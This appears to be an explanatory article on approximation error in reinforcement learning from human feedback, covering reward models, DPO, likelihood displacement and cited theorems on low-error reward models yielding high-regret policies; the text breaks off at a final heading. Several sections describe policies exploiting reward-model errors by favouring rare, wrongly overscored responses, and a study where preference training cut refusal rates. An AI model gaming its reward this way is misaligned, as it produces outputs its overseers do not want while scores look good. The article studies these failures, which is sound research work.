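# Approximation error in reinforcement learning from human feedback and its effect on unseen prompts and responses

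## What approximation error is in reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of on a score that a designer wrote in advance. It suits tasks in which good work is easy to recognise but hard to define, such as writing a helpful answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern method to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. That earlier method inferred an objective from comparisons between behaviours. Researchers later applied RLHF to simulated robots and Atari games, then to language models, and it is now a common late stage in training chat assistants.

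People can judge only a tiny share of the prompts users might write and the responses a model might give. Developers use a function with a limited number of adjustable parameters to extend these judgements to the rest. Sometimes no setting of the parameters makes the function match what it is meant to represent. The resulting error is called *approximation error*, and neither more data nor longer training reduces it.

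### From comparisons to a trained policy

Developers start with a language model trained on large amounts of text, and usually fine-tune it on example answers that people have written. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The model before preference training is the *reference policy*.

Next the developers sample several responses to the same prompt and ask people which they prefer. To turn such choices into numbers, RLHF assumes a *true reward* r(x, y), a score for response y to prompt x that lies behind the human judgements and that training never observes directly. The usual link between score and choice is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

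P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so comparisons can never determine the absolute level of the reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change any predicted choice.

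The *reward model* is a network trained on these comparisons to predict the true reward. It is often the language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the parameters to maximise the probability of the recorded choices, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the data, where y_w is the chosen response and y_l is the rejected one.

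The last stage trains the policy to score well with the reward model without moving too far from the reference policy. The objective is to maximise, on average over prompts,

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and is zero when the two agree. The weight β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving. According to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the main reason for the penalty is to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that made this stage popular, samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and raises or lowers their probabilities in steps of limited size.

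*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data. The reward model's training data covered 33,000 prompts. Labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. The reinforcement-learning stage then used 31,000 prompts without any human labels, so only the reward model scored the new responses.

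Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning stage. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces r with an *implicit reward*, β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). This is the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's, multiplied by the penalty weight β. A response therefore has a high implicit reward when training has made it much more probable than it was under the reference policy.

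### States and actions

In reinforcement learning, an agent in a *state* takes an *action* and receives a reward. A language model fits this description in two ways. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" If an action is a whole response, the prompt is the state, "The capital is Canberra" is a single action, and the episode ends after one step. If an action is a token, a word or fragment of a word that the model generates one at a time, then the prompt followed by "The capital is" is a state, and "Canberra" is one of the actions available in that state.

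*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) sets out the token version in full. The set of actions is the model's vocabulary, which has about 32,000 tokens in Meta's LLaMA models. Each step from one state to the next is deterministic, because the new state is the old text plus the chosen token. The reward normally comes only when the response is complete, since people seldom judge partial responses.

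The two descriptions can apply to the same system. Ouyang and colleagues treat the task as a one-step problem, in which the language model responds to a prompt and the reward model scores the response, but they apply the KL penalty to each token. This is consistent because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the log ratio for the response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens.

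### Tables and shared parameters

With few prompts and few responses, a table could hold a separate entry for each combination. Long and Han (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, call this the tabular setting. The best methods for it need samples in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions. This is infeasible for language, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows roughly 10^450 different hundred-token responses to a single prompt. A more important drawback here is that changing one entry leaves all the others unchanged, so a judgement on one response provides no information about any other.

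*Function approximation* replaces the table with a function whose parameters all the entries share. The simplest case in RLHF is a linear reward, which Liu and colleagues use as their running model:

r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y).

Here φ(x, y) is a list of numbers, called features, that the language model computes from the prompt and the response, and η is a list of weights, one for each feature. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features and the largest GPT-3 has 12,288. For LLaMA 7B with the features held fixed, 4,096 weights determine the score of every response to every prompt. If a single comparison changes these weights, it also changes the scores of many texts that nobody has read.

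An architecture's *model class* is the set of functions it can represent by changing its trainable parameters. The problem is *realisable* if this class contains the target function, and the model is *misspecified* if it does not. In the linear example, two responses with identical features must receive identical scores, even if people strongly prefer one of them. Developers usually train the whole network, not only the final weights, which makes the class far larger. It is hard to establish whether this larger class contains the true reward, because nobody can observe the true reward.

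RLHF approximates up to three functions in this way. The reward model approximates the true reward, and the policy network approximates the policy that would do best on the training objective. PPO adds a value network, or *critic*, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. Training compares the actual outcome with the critic's predictions to decide which tokens to credit. Ouyang and colleagues initialized their critic from a copy of the reward model. Each network has its own function class and its own target, so a larger class for one doesn't reduce the approximation error of the others. For example, a reward model may rank every answer correctly while the policy trained on it cannot produce the right answer for every prompt.

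### Splitting the total error

A trained model can fall short for reasons other than the limits of its class. The standard way of keeping the reasons apart comes from Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, who were studying prediction in general. They compare four functions: the best one possible, the best one in the model class, the member of the class that does best on the available sample, and the function that training actually returns. The total excess loss is the distance from the top of this ladder to the bottom, and each rung accounts for part of it:

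total error = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error.

| Error | The gap it measures | With a larger model class | With more data | With more exact training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | best in the class against best possible | falls | no change | no change |
| Estimation | best on the sample against best in the class | rises | falls | no change |
| Optimisation | what training returns against best on the sample | varies | varies | falls |

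Bottou and Bousquet give these directions as typical, and exceptions exist. The best member of a richer class is closer to the target, but a richer class can also fit chance patterns in a small sample in more ways. A developer with a fixed labelling budget therefore cannot assume that the largest class is the safest.

None of the three terms includes error caused by disagreement among the judges. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so even a reward model that matched the true reward exactly would mispredict many individual choices. The best possible predictor would make those mistakes too, and the three terms together measure only the loss beyond that predictor's.

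Long and Han apply the same split to reinforcement learning, where it is harder to use. A predictor is normally tested on the kind of input it was trained on, but a policy helps determine which states and actions come up. An estimate that is accurate on the training data may therefore be poor on the data that the new policy generates, which nobody knows in advance. They call this distribution mismatch. It clearly occurs in RLHF. Most of the comparisons for InstructGPT involved responses from the supervised models, but the reward model then scored responses from a policy that was moving away from them. The quantity that matters also changes to *regret*, the true reward lost by using the learned policy instead of the best one, so an error in a reward model or a critic counts only through its effect on the policy.

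### Looser uses of the term

Papers on RLHF use these terms less strictly, and may call any gap between the learned reward and the true one "approximation error" or something similar. For example, *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) bounds the policy's regret by a "reward model mis-specification error", which is the largest discrepancy, over all pairs of responses, between the true and learned differences in reward. A reward model from a class rich enough to represent the true reward could still have a large error by this measure if it had learned from only fifty comparisons, even though more comparisons would remove the error. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) uses the more neutral phrase "reward errors" for any disagreement between the two rewards, whatever its cause.

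Other papers use "approximation error" to mean the error introduced by a mathematical simplification, rather than a limit on what a network can represent. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) derives a training loss by substituting the reference policy's probabilities for the optimal policy's, and its "approximation error" is the error from that substitution. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), the term means the difference between an objective and a simpler local version of it. Both errors shrink as β grows, because a heavy penalty keeps the policies close together.

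Some theoretical work assumes that approximation error in the strict sense is zero. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) divide a policy's shortfall into concentration, optimisation and generalisation error. They have no term for approximation error because they assume that the true reward is a linear function of the features and so lies inside the class. Their bound on the shortfall of the best policy for the sampled prompts shrinks roughly with the inverse square root of the number of prompts. This result concerns estimation and does not cover true rewards that are not linear. The appendix to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also uses "estimation error" in the strict sense, comparing the best reward function on the sample with the best on the whole population, both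 from the same parametrised family.

Wrong scores on unseen text are the errors easiest to mistake for approximation error. Chaudhari and colleagues suppose a reward model flexible enough to reproduce the true reward perfectly on every prompt and response that people have judged. It can still be badly wrong elsewhere, because many functions agree on the judged cases and differ on all the others. They reasonably attribute this misgeneralisation to scarce feedback combined with function approximation, but it is not approximation error in the strict sense, because their flexible model would have scored the remaining cases correctly if people had judged them.

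In practice, a fault counts as approximation error if it would remain even with unlimited data and perfect training. This test assumes that the data includes the relevant kinds of responses. If a million judgements never include a certain kind of response, they don't determine its score. That is a problem of *coverage*, which is how much probability the training data gives to the responses that a policy of interest would produce.

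### Two prompts and one parameter

An example small enough to work out by hand shows the three errors separately. Suppose that users send only two prompts, s1 in 70% of cases and s2 in 30%, and that the policy can give only two responses, A and B. Response A earns a true reward of 1 on s1 and 0 on s2, and response B earns the reverse. Assume also that the reward is known exactly and that there is no KL penalty, so any error comes from the policy.

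A table has one entry for each prompt. It can choose A on s1 and B on s2, and it earns 1.0. Now take a policy with a single parameter p, the probability of answering A, which both prompts share. Its expected reward is

0.7 × p + 0.3 × (1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p.

The best setting is p = 1, which always answers A and earns 0.7, so the approximation error is 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3. All of this error comes from s2, because users who send it always get the wrong answer. Perfect knowledge of the reward and of the 70/30 mixture does not help them, because p = 1 is the best setting given that knowledge. A KL penalty would change the numbers but would not let the policy distinguish the prompts. Giving each prompt its own parameter would reduce the approximation error to zero.

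Suppose next that training stops early, at p = 0.9. The reward is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and the 0.04 lost by stopping early is optimisation error. Total regret is 0.34, of which further training can recover only the 0.04. Because the policy is too small to answer both prompts correctly, that training raises the average reward but makes the answers to s2 worse. Users who send s2 get the right answer one time in ten at p = 0.9 and never at p = 1.

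Estimation error arises here only when the sample is unlucky. Suppose the developers train on eleven prompts, six of them s2 and five s1. The best single answer on that sample is B, so perfect training sets p = 0, and the policy earns 0.3 with real users. The best policy in the class earns 0.4 more, so the estimation error is 0.4. Adding the approximation error of 0.3 gives a total regret of 0.7. A sample of eleven has a majority of s2 about 8% of the time. With 101 prompts the chance is below one in ten thousand, so the estimation error nearly disappears, but the approximation error is still 0.3. The table would have had no regret even on the unlucky sample, because both prompts occur in it and the table can give each its own answer.

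The approximation error of 0.3 also depends on how common each prompt is. If s1 and s2 were equally common, no value of p could earn more than 0.5, and the same class would have an approximation error of 0.5. If s2 became the more common prompt after training, the policy would still answer A and would no longer be the best in its class.

Given a new prompt, s3, the one-parameter policy answers A regardless of what the prompt is. That answer is right only if A happens to suit s3, and no amount of training on s1 and s2 would have changed it. The table has no trained entry for s3, so its response is whatever that entry held before training.

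## A response nobody judged: how shared features extend human comparisons

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) use an example with three responses to show how shared features extend a comparison to a response that nobody judged. Most of the paper concerns theorems about coverage and a hybrid training method, HyPO, but two small simulations also deal with responses that the comparisons leave out.

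### Three answers, one comparison

The example has a single prompt and three possible responses, with feature vectors [1, 0], [½, ½] and [0, 1]. Song and colleagues leave the features abstract, but suppose that the first number measures brevity and the second measures detail, so that the responses are a short, a medium and a long answer. People compare only the short and medium answers. The reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third.

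If the true reward is linear in the features with weights [1, 10], the short answer is worth 1, the medium answer 5.5 and the long answer 10. The paper prints the weights as [10, 1], but the two numbers appear to be swapped. With [10, 1], the unseen long answer would be the worst of the three and training would lower its probability, whereas the paper concludes that training raises it.

With unlimited comparisons, the medium answer beats the short one σ(4.5) = 98.9% of the time, which fixes the difference between their rewards at 4.5. For a linear reward with weights η₁ and η₂, that difference equals (η₂ − η₁)/2, and so does the difference between the long answer and the medium one. A linear reward model that fits the data must therefore score the long answer 4.5 above the medium one, although nobody has judged a long answer. The comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards,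 but that level does not affect the policy.

The policy that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Song and colleagues give no value for β. Setting it to 4.5 keeps the arithmetic simple, because each increase of 4.5 in reward then multiplies the probability by e, about 2.72. The three probabilities are in the ratio 1 : 2.72 : 7.39.

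| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | [1, 0] | [½, ½] | [0, 1] |
| In the comparisons? | yes | yes | no |
| Learned reward | 1 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Trained policy | 9% | 24% | 67% |

The trained policy correctly favours a response that is not in the data, and expected true reward rises from 5.5 to 8.09. DPO reaches the same policy if the policy's probabilities are proportional to the exponential of a linear function of the features, because the implicit reward is then linear too. Both responses in the data become less likely, including the medium answer, which people preferred almost every time.

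### When the long answer is worthless

Now suppose the long answer is a page of rambling with a true reward of 0. None of the comparisons involved that answer, so the comparisons, the fitted reward and the trained policy all stay the same. The reference policy's expected true reward is (1 + 5.5 + 0)/3 = 2.17. The trained policy's is 0.09 × 1 + 0.245 × 5.5 + 0.665 × 0 = 1.44, so training has made the model worse. A weaker penalty makes the result worse still. At β = 1, the policy gives the long answer 98.9% of the probability, and its expected true reward is about 0.06.

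No linear reward fits the three true values. The medium answer's features lie exactly halfway between those of the other two, so a linear reward that gives those two their true values of 1 and 0 must give the medium answer 0.5, but its true value is 5.5. Yet the reward model predicts exactly how often people choose the medium answer over the short one, both in the training data and in held-out comparisons of the same pair, so collecting more of these comparisons would not reveal the error.

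Part of the loss is a coverage problem, since people could have judged the long answer. Suppose they compare all three pairs equally often and without limit. The best linear fit then scores the short answer highest, the medium answer 0.32 lower and the long answer 0.32 lower still. At β = 4.5, the resulting policy gives the short, medium and long answers 36%, 33% and 31%, and it earns 2.19. With a separate reward entry for each answer, the policy would give them 22%, 60% and 18%, and it would earn 3.53. The new comparisons undo the harm, but the remaining gap of 1.34 is due to approximation error, because a linear reward can never rank the medium answer first, however many people prefer it.

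A third feature that only the long answer has would remove the approximation error, but the original comparison of short with medium would then no longer determine the long answer's score.

### Simulations with and without shared features

Song and colleagues test the favourable case on a larger scale, with 100 responses and 16 features. They draw 99 of the feature vectors at random, scaled so that the absolute values in each sum to 1, and set the last to [1, 0, 0, …]. The true reward is linear, with a weight of 5 on the first feature and weights between −2 and 2 on the rest. This makes the last response the best, with a reward of 5. They generate 10,000 comparisons among only the first 50 responses, whose features span all 16 dimensions.

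They train one policy with DPO and another by fitting a reward model and optimising against it. In both runs, the average log probability of the preferred responses falls, while the log probability of the best response, which appears in no comparison, rises. The result confirms the three-answer example but cannot show how often real training behaves this way, because the true reward was linear in the same features the learner used.

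The other simulation removes the shared features. It has 500 responses, each with its own reward drawn at random between −10 and 10, and 10,000 comparisons among the first 250. DPO raised the average probability of the 250 unseen responses regardless of their rewards. Those rewards averaged about 0, while the best of the 250 compared responses would typically have a reward above 9.

The size of this effect is hard to interpret. If each response had its own score and training began from a uniform policy, a plain gradient step would raise one judged score and lower another by the same amount. Exponentiating the scores means that these changes can only increase the judged responses' total probability. The rise that Song and colleagues report therefore probably depends on a detail of the set-up that the paper does not give. The two simulations also differ in the number of responses and the range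 of rewards, so they do not isolate the effect of the features.

However, DPO's loss permits such a rise. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that the same loss also follows from an objective that applies the penalty only to the judged responses. If some unjudged response scores at least as high as the judged ones, the best policy for that objective cuts each judged response to at most 1/e, or 37%, of its reference probability. With rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10 and β = 4.5, that policy gives the short, medium and long answers probabilities of 1.7%, 4.5% and 93.8%. The medium answer is still 2.72 times as likely as the short one, as it was in the policy with 9%, 24% and 67%, so the two policies have the same DPO loss. A table can represent both, but the linear policy can represent only the one with 9%, 24% and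 67%, because its features tie the long answer's probability to the other two.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that DPO has no term that directly raises the probability of a good response missing from the data. Any well-founded increase has to come through parameters that response shares with others. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports this effect in a language model: after a single training step on one comparison, the preferred response and responses with a similar meaning became more likely, while the probabilities of unrelated responses hardly changed. Function approximation thus makes it possible to generalise to unjudged responses, but it also makes generalisation fail where people's preferences don't follow the model's features, because the model extends a preference along those features regardless.

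### Why both judged responses become less likely

The medium answer's loss of probability has a counterpart in real training. Several groups reported in 2024 that DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. It can happen because DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two log probabilities, which widens whenever the rejected response's log probability falls faster.

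In *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), DPO training of Pythia-410M, a small open model, widened the gap between the log probabilities of preferred and rejected responses by 14.45, while the log probability of the preferred responses fell by 11.90. The log probability of a set of unrelated responses fell by 27.55, so the lost probability went to text that the experiment did not track. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log probability of both preferred and rejected responses also fell on a held-out test set, which the model had not trained on.

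*Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracks the combined probability of the two judged responses and infers from its decline that DPO moves probability to text unlike the training data. This inference is weaker than it looks because any particular long response starts with a very small probability, and the probability it loses could go to a close paraphrase.

Song and colleagues regard the fall as desirable when the data contains only mediocre responses and the features point to a better one. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. By this standard, the displacement in the same trained policy is benign when the long answer is worth 10 and catastrophic when it is worth 0.

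A formula in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) shows how shared parameters produce the fall. Let s_w be the direction in parameter space that raises the preferred response's log probability fastest, and s_l the same for the rejected response. Under DPO, the preferred response's log probability changes at a rate proportional to

‖s_w‖² − s_w · s_l.

The first term comes from pushing the preferred response up, and the second from pushing the rejected response down. If the two directions overlap enough, the downward push outweighs the upward one. In the three-answer example, the medium answer's features equal the policy's average features at the start, so s_w is zero and the medium answer's probability does not change at first. As soon as the policy shifts probability towards the long answer, the second term exceeds the first and the medium answer's probability starts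 to fall.

Razin and colleagues derive which responses gain probability in its place for the simplest case, one prompt and one-token responses. A language model's last layer stores a vector for each token, and a token gains most when its vector points in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. The three answers follow the same rule. The medium answer's features minus the short answer's are [−½, ½], and the long answer's features align with that direction better than the medium answer's do.

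They tested this with real vectors by training three models on single prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. This may be because "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, which largely cancels when one vector is subtracted from the other. Other cases were harmless. For example, when they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", most of the probability of "Yes" moved to variants such as "yes".

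Some earlier work blamed limited model capacity, which would make displacement a symptom of approximation error. The single-prompt runs show that displacement can occur without limited capacity. OLMo-1B gave "No" a probability of 0.85 before DPO began, so the model could clearly represent a policy that answers "No". A falling probability for preferred responses is therefore not by itself evidence that a model is too small.

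The consequences are more serious when few responses are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO reduced performance in mathematics and reasoning, and notes that only a few responses to such problems are correct. Razin and colleagues found a similar problem in safety training. They sampled two responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each unsafe prompt, then trained the model with DPO to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so on those prompts the model was learning to prefer one refusal to another. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% on the training prompts and dropped similarly on held-out prompts.

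Razin and colleagues then scored each pair by how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses were, and trained on only the least similar 5% of pairs. This prevented the drop. Adding a loss term that directly raises the preferred response's probability also prevented it, but increased refusals less than filtering did.

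## A reward model with low test error and a policy with high regret

In the three-answer example, no comparison included the long answer, so no test on similar comparisons could reveal that answer's false score. A test that includes the bad response can still miss the problem, because it averages the reward model's errors over the data, whereas a policy trained on that reward model concentrates on whichever responses score highest. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *error-regret mismatch* for a reward model with low error that produces a policy with high regret, and proves when this can happen.

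### One bad response in a hundred

Suppose the reference policy gives a bad response with 1% probability. Its true reward is 0, but the reward model predicts 2. Every other response has a true reward and a predicted reward of 1. The mean squared error is 0.01 × 2² = 0.04, and only about 2% of pairs sampled from the reference policy compare the bad response with a different one.

The exp(r/β) rule from the three-answer example multiplies the bad response's probability relative to the others by exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 0.1.

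An error of 0.04 is arguably not low in the first case, because the true reward hardly varies and a reward model that gave every response 0.99 would have an error of only 0.0099. The second case in the table avoids this problem because the true reward varies more. Half of the other responses now have a true and a predicted reward of 0, and the rest still have 1. The squared error is again 0.04, but the correlation between true and predicted reward is now 0.92.

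| | Reference policy | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All other responses worth 1** | | | | |
| Probability of the bad response | 1% | 2.7% | 7% | 99.6% |
| Expected true reward | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.004 |
| **Half of the others worth 0** | | | | |
| Probability of the bad response | 1% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 99.8% |
| Expected true reward | 0.495 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.002 |

In the second case, training helps until β falls to about 0.5, and weakening the penalty further destroys the gain. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) gives a formula that explains the reversal. The change in true reward equals the covariance, under the reference policy, between the true reward and exp(predicted reward/β), with the exponential divided by its average. Ordinary responses, which the reward model scores correctly, dominate this covariance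 when β is large, but the response with the highest predicted reward dominates it when β is small.

### When low error is enough

Fluri and colleagues consider a data distribution D over prompts and responses, a tolerated error ε and a regret limit L. They define a reward model's error as the average absolute difference between learned and true reward under D, divided by the range of the true reward. They rescale regret so that the best policy has regret 0 and the worst has regret 1. D is *safe* if, for every reward model with error of at most ε, every policy that is optimal for the learned reward has regret below L. A single reward model that fails this condition makes D unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it. Because the error is an exact average over D, a larger test set would not change whether D is safe.

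Their positive result requires D to give every prompt-response pair a positive probability. For any L above 0, some ε is then small enough to make D safe. The reason is that the error on a single pair, as a share of the reward's range, cannot exceed ε divided by that pair's probability. As ε shrinks, the learned reward approaches the true reward everywhere, until a policy that is optimal for one is good enough for the other. A sufficient condition is

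ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × min D × L.

Here R is the true reward, J is a policy's expected total reward, γ is the discount applied to later rewards, and min D is the probability of the rarest pair. With one prompt and one step, the terms in γ and the two ranges cancel, which leaves ε < 0.71 × min D × L. If the other 99% in the first case is a single response, this condition guarantees safety when ε is below 0.0071 for L = 1. The exact threshold is 0.01, because the smallest harmful error raises the bad response's score from 0 to 1, where it ties with the good one. The gap between the two thresholds agrees with the paper's proof that the condition is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

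The condition is useless for language. A prompt has 10^450 possible hundred-token responses, so the least likely one has a probability of at most 10^−450, and the tolerated error would have to be even smaller.

### When it is not enough

The negative result is that, for an ε fixed in advance, D is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and D gives a total probability below ε to all the prompt-response pairs that policy can produce. The proof raises the true reward to its maximum on those pairs only. The altered reward has an error below ε, but the bad policy is optimal for it.

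Choosing D more carefully does not always help. If at least 1/ε policies have regret of at least L, and no two of them produce the same pair, then every choice of D is unsafe. The probabilities of their sets of pairs add up to at most 1, so at least one set has a probability of at most ε. For ε = 0.01, a hundred bad responses to a single prompt are enough.

Fluri and colleagues also prove that, without a penalty, D is safe exactly when its probabilities satisfy a list of linear inequalities. With two responses worth 0 and 1, the inequalities require each response to have a probability above ε. In general, the inequalities depend on the true reward, so developers can't compute them for a real system.

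The paper's example is a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Harmful answers can have many styles, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some styles will be very rare in the training data. A reward model can give high scores to answers in one of these rare styles with almost no increase in its average error. However, regret is an average over prompts. If 1% of prompts are dangerous requests and every prompt has the same range of rewards, a chatbot that complies with every dangerous request has a regret of only 0.01. The theorem therefore applies to this example only if L is that low, or if the true reward is far lower for such answers than for ordinary mistakes.

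### Adding the penalty

Fluri and colleagues also prove positive and negative results for penalised training. The positive result again requires D to cover every pair. The penalty must also be continuous and smallest at the reference policy, and the reference policy must not already be optimal for the penalised true reward. Under these conditions, some ε guarantees that the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy. The result does not guarantee regret below any chosen limit, because the penalty restricts how far the policy can improve even with a perfect reward model.

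The negative result uses a deterministic policy with the lowest possible true reward. D is unsafe if the pairs this policy produces have a total probability of at most ε/(1 + C) under D, where C is a finite constant that depends on the task, the policy, L, the penalty and its weight. The proof again raises the reward on rare pairs, but the false reward must be large enough to outweigh the penalty, so the pairs must be rarer.

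A further theorem covers standard RLHF, with whole responses as actions, comparisons sampled from the reference policy, and a KL penalty. It measures error by the predicted choice probabilities. The reference policy must give every response a positive probability, and each prompt must have at least one response that is both bad and sufficiently improbable. "Bad" means a true reward below

(1 − L) × highest reward for the prompt + L × lowest reward for the prompt.

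Under these conditions, a reward model can predict choices to within ε and still lead to a policy with regret of at least L, whatever the distribution of prompts. Fluri and colleagues expect real language models to meet the conditions because these models give most of their probability to a tiny fraction of possible responses.

The first case in the table shows why the KL penalty gives so little protection against rare responses. At β = 1, the bad response must have a predicted reward of 5.6 to take half of the policy's probability, which means an average absolute error of 0.056. If its reference probability is one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the predicted reward must be 14.8, but the average error is only 0.000015. As the response gets rarer, the required predicted reward grows only logarithmically, while the response's weight in the test error shrinks in proportion to its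 reference probability.

### Many reward functions fit the same judgements

The theorems show that harmful reward models with low error exist. Chaudhari and colleagues use two ratios to explain why training might produce one. *Context coverage* is the number of judged prompts divided by the number of possible prompts. *Output coverage* is the number of judged responses divided by the number of possible responses to the judged prompts. Both are close to zero in practice, so the judgements leave the reward function underdetermined.

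The linear reward for LLaMA 7B has 4,096 weights. Even if each comparison gave an exact difference in reward, a thousand comparisons would leave at least 3,096 independent ways to change the weights without changing any fitted difference. Those changes can alter the scores of other responses by any amount. The two ratios are less useful for comparing datasets, because they count texts and ignore how likely each text is. Every feasible dataset has an output coverage near zero, even one that contains nearly every response the policy will produce.

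Chaudhari and colleagues also derive an expression for the resulting loss of performance. It sums, over prompts nobody judged, the gap between exp(true reward/β) and exp(learned reward/β), weighted by the true reward and by the probabilities of the prompt and the response. The expression correctly implies that a larger β limits the loss but also reduces the improvement where the reward model is right. It is an unreliable measure of the loss's size because it assumes correct rewards for every response to a judged prompt and omits the constants that make probabilities sum to one. Without those constants, a response with a true reward of 0 contributes nothing, so the expression would give no loss for the 1% example.

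In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) call this failure reward misgeneralisation. They say it can arise even from correctly labelled data, for example when a reward model relies on a feature that only happened to accompany good responses. They class it as a fundamental limitation because many reward functions can fit even an infinite dataset. This does not contradict the positive theorem, which assumes that the data covers every pair. Collecting new labels on the policy's own responses helps, but Casper and colleagues warn that it can also entrench errors. Features with overestimated rewards become more common in the new data, while those with underestimated rewards disappear, so the underestimates go uncorrected.

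Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) observed this underdetermination directly in *Helping or Herding?*. For each of three tasks and three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds, with five fine-tuning runs from each of five pretraining runs. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. On the summarisation task, for example, the smallest averaged 65.8% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on both summarisation and dialogue. Reinforcement learning on the summarisation task made their rankings diverge further, especially under a weak penalty. The compared models had the same architecture and preference data, so a difference in model class cannot explain the disagreement.

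### How approximation error makes it worse

All of this can happen without misspecification. In the 1% example, a reward model whose class contains the true reward would learn the correct score for the bad response from enough data, because that response makes up 1% of the samples.

If the class does not contain the true reward, the approximation error and the policy's shift towards rare responses multiply each other. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, study least-squares prediction when the distribution of inputs changes after training. Let ε be the largest error that the best function in the class makes on any input, and let C be the largest factor by which any input becomes more common. With n examples, the squared error on the new distribution is at most on the order of

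C × ε² + C × log(number of functions in the class/δ)/n,

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The second term vanishes with more data. The first is zero if the class contains the target, but otherwise it stays. Amortila and colleagues prove that least squares can actually incur an error of almost C × ε², even though the class contains a function whose error is only ε² on every distribution.

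Their construction carries over to the 1% example. Suppose the class contains only two reward functions. The "even" one assigns a reward of 0.2 to the bad response and 0.8 to the others, so it is wrong by 0.2 everywhere and has a squared error of 0.04. The "uneven" one assigns 1.99 to the bad response and 1 to the others, for a squared error of 0.0396. With unlimited data, least squares picks the uneven function. At β = 0.1, the resulting policy produces the bad response with probability 99.5%, compared with 0.0025% for a policy trained on the even function. On the resulting policy's responses, the uneven function's squared error is 3.94, about a hundred times its test error.

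Amortila and colleagues avoid this amplification by comparing functions only on inputs where their predictions differ substantially. Here the predictions differ substantially only on the bad response, so their method selects the even function. Their guarantee covers numerical targets, not pairwise preferences. Averaging several reward models is a weaker remedy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging n models approaches the ideal result at a rate of 1/√n, but this can hold only if the models' errors cancel, and errors from a limitation they all share would not. Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging reduced the problem, but dialogue policies still overused formulaic answer formats because every reward model in the group gave those formats higher scores.

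### How often the worst case occurs

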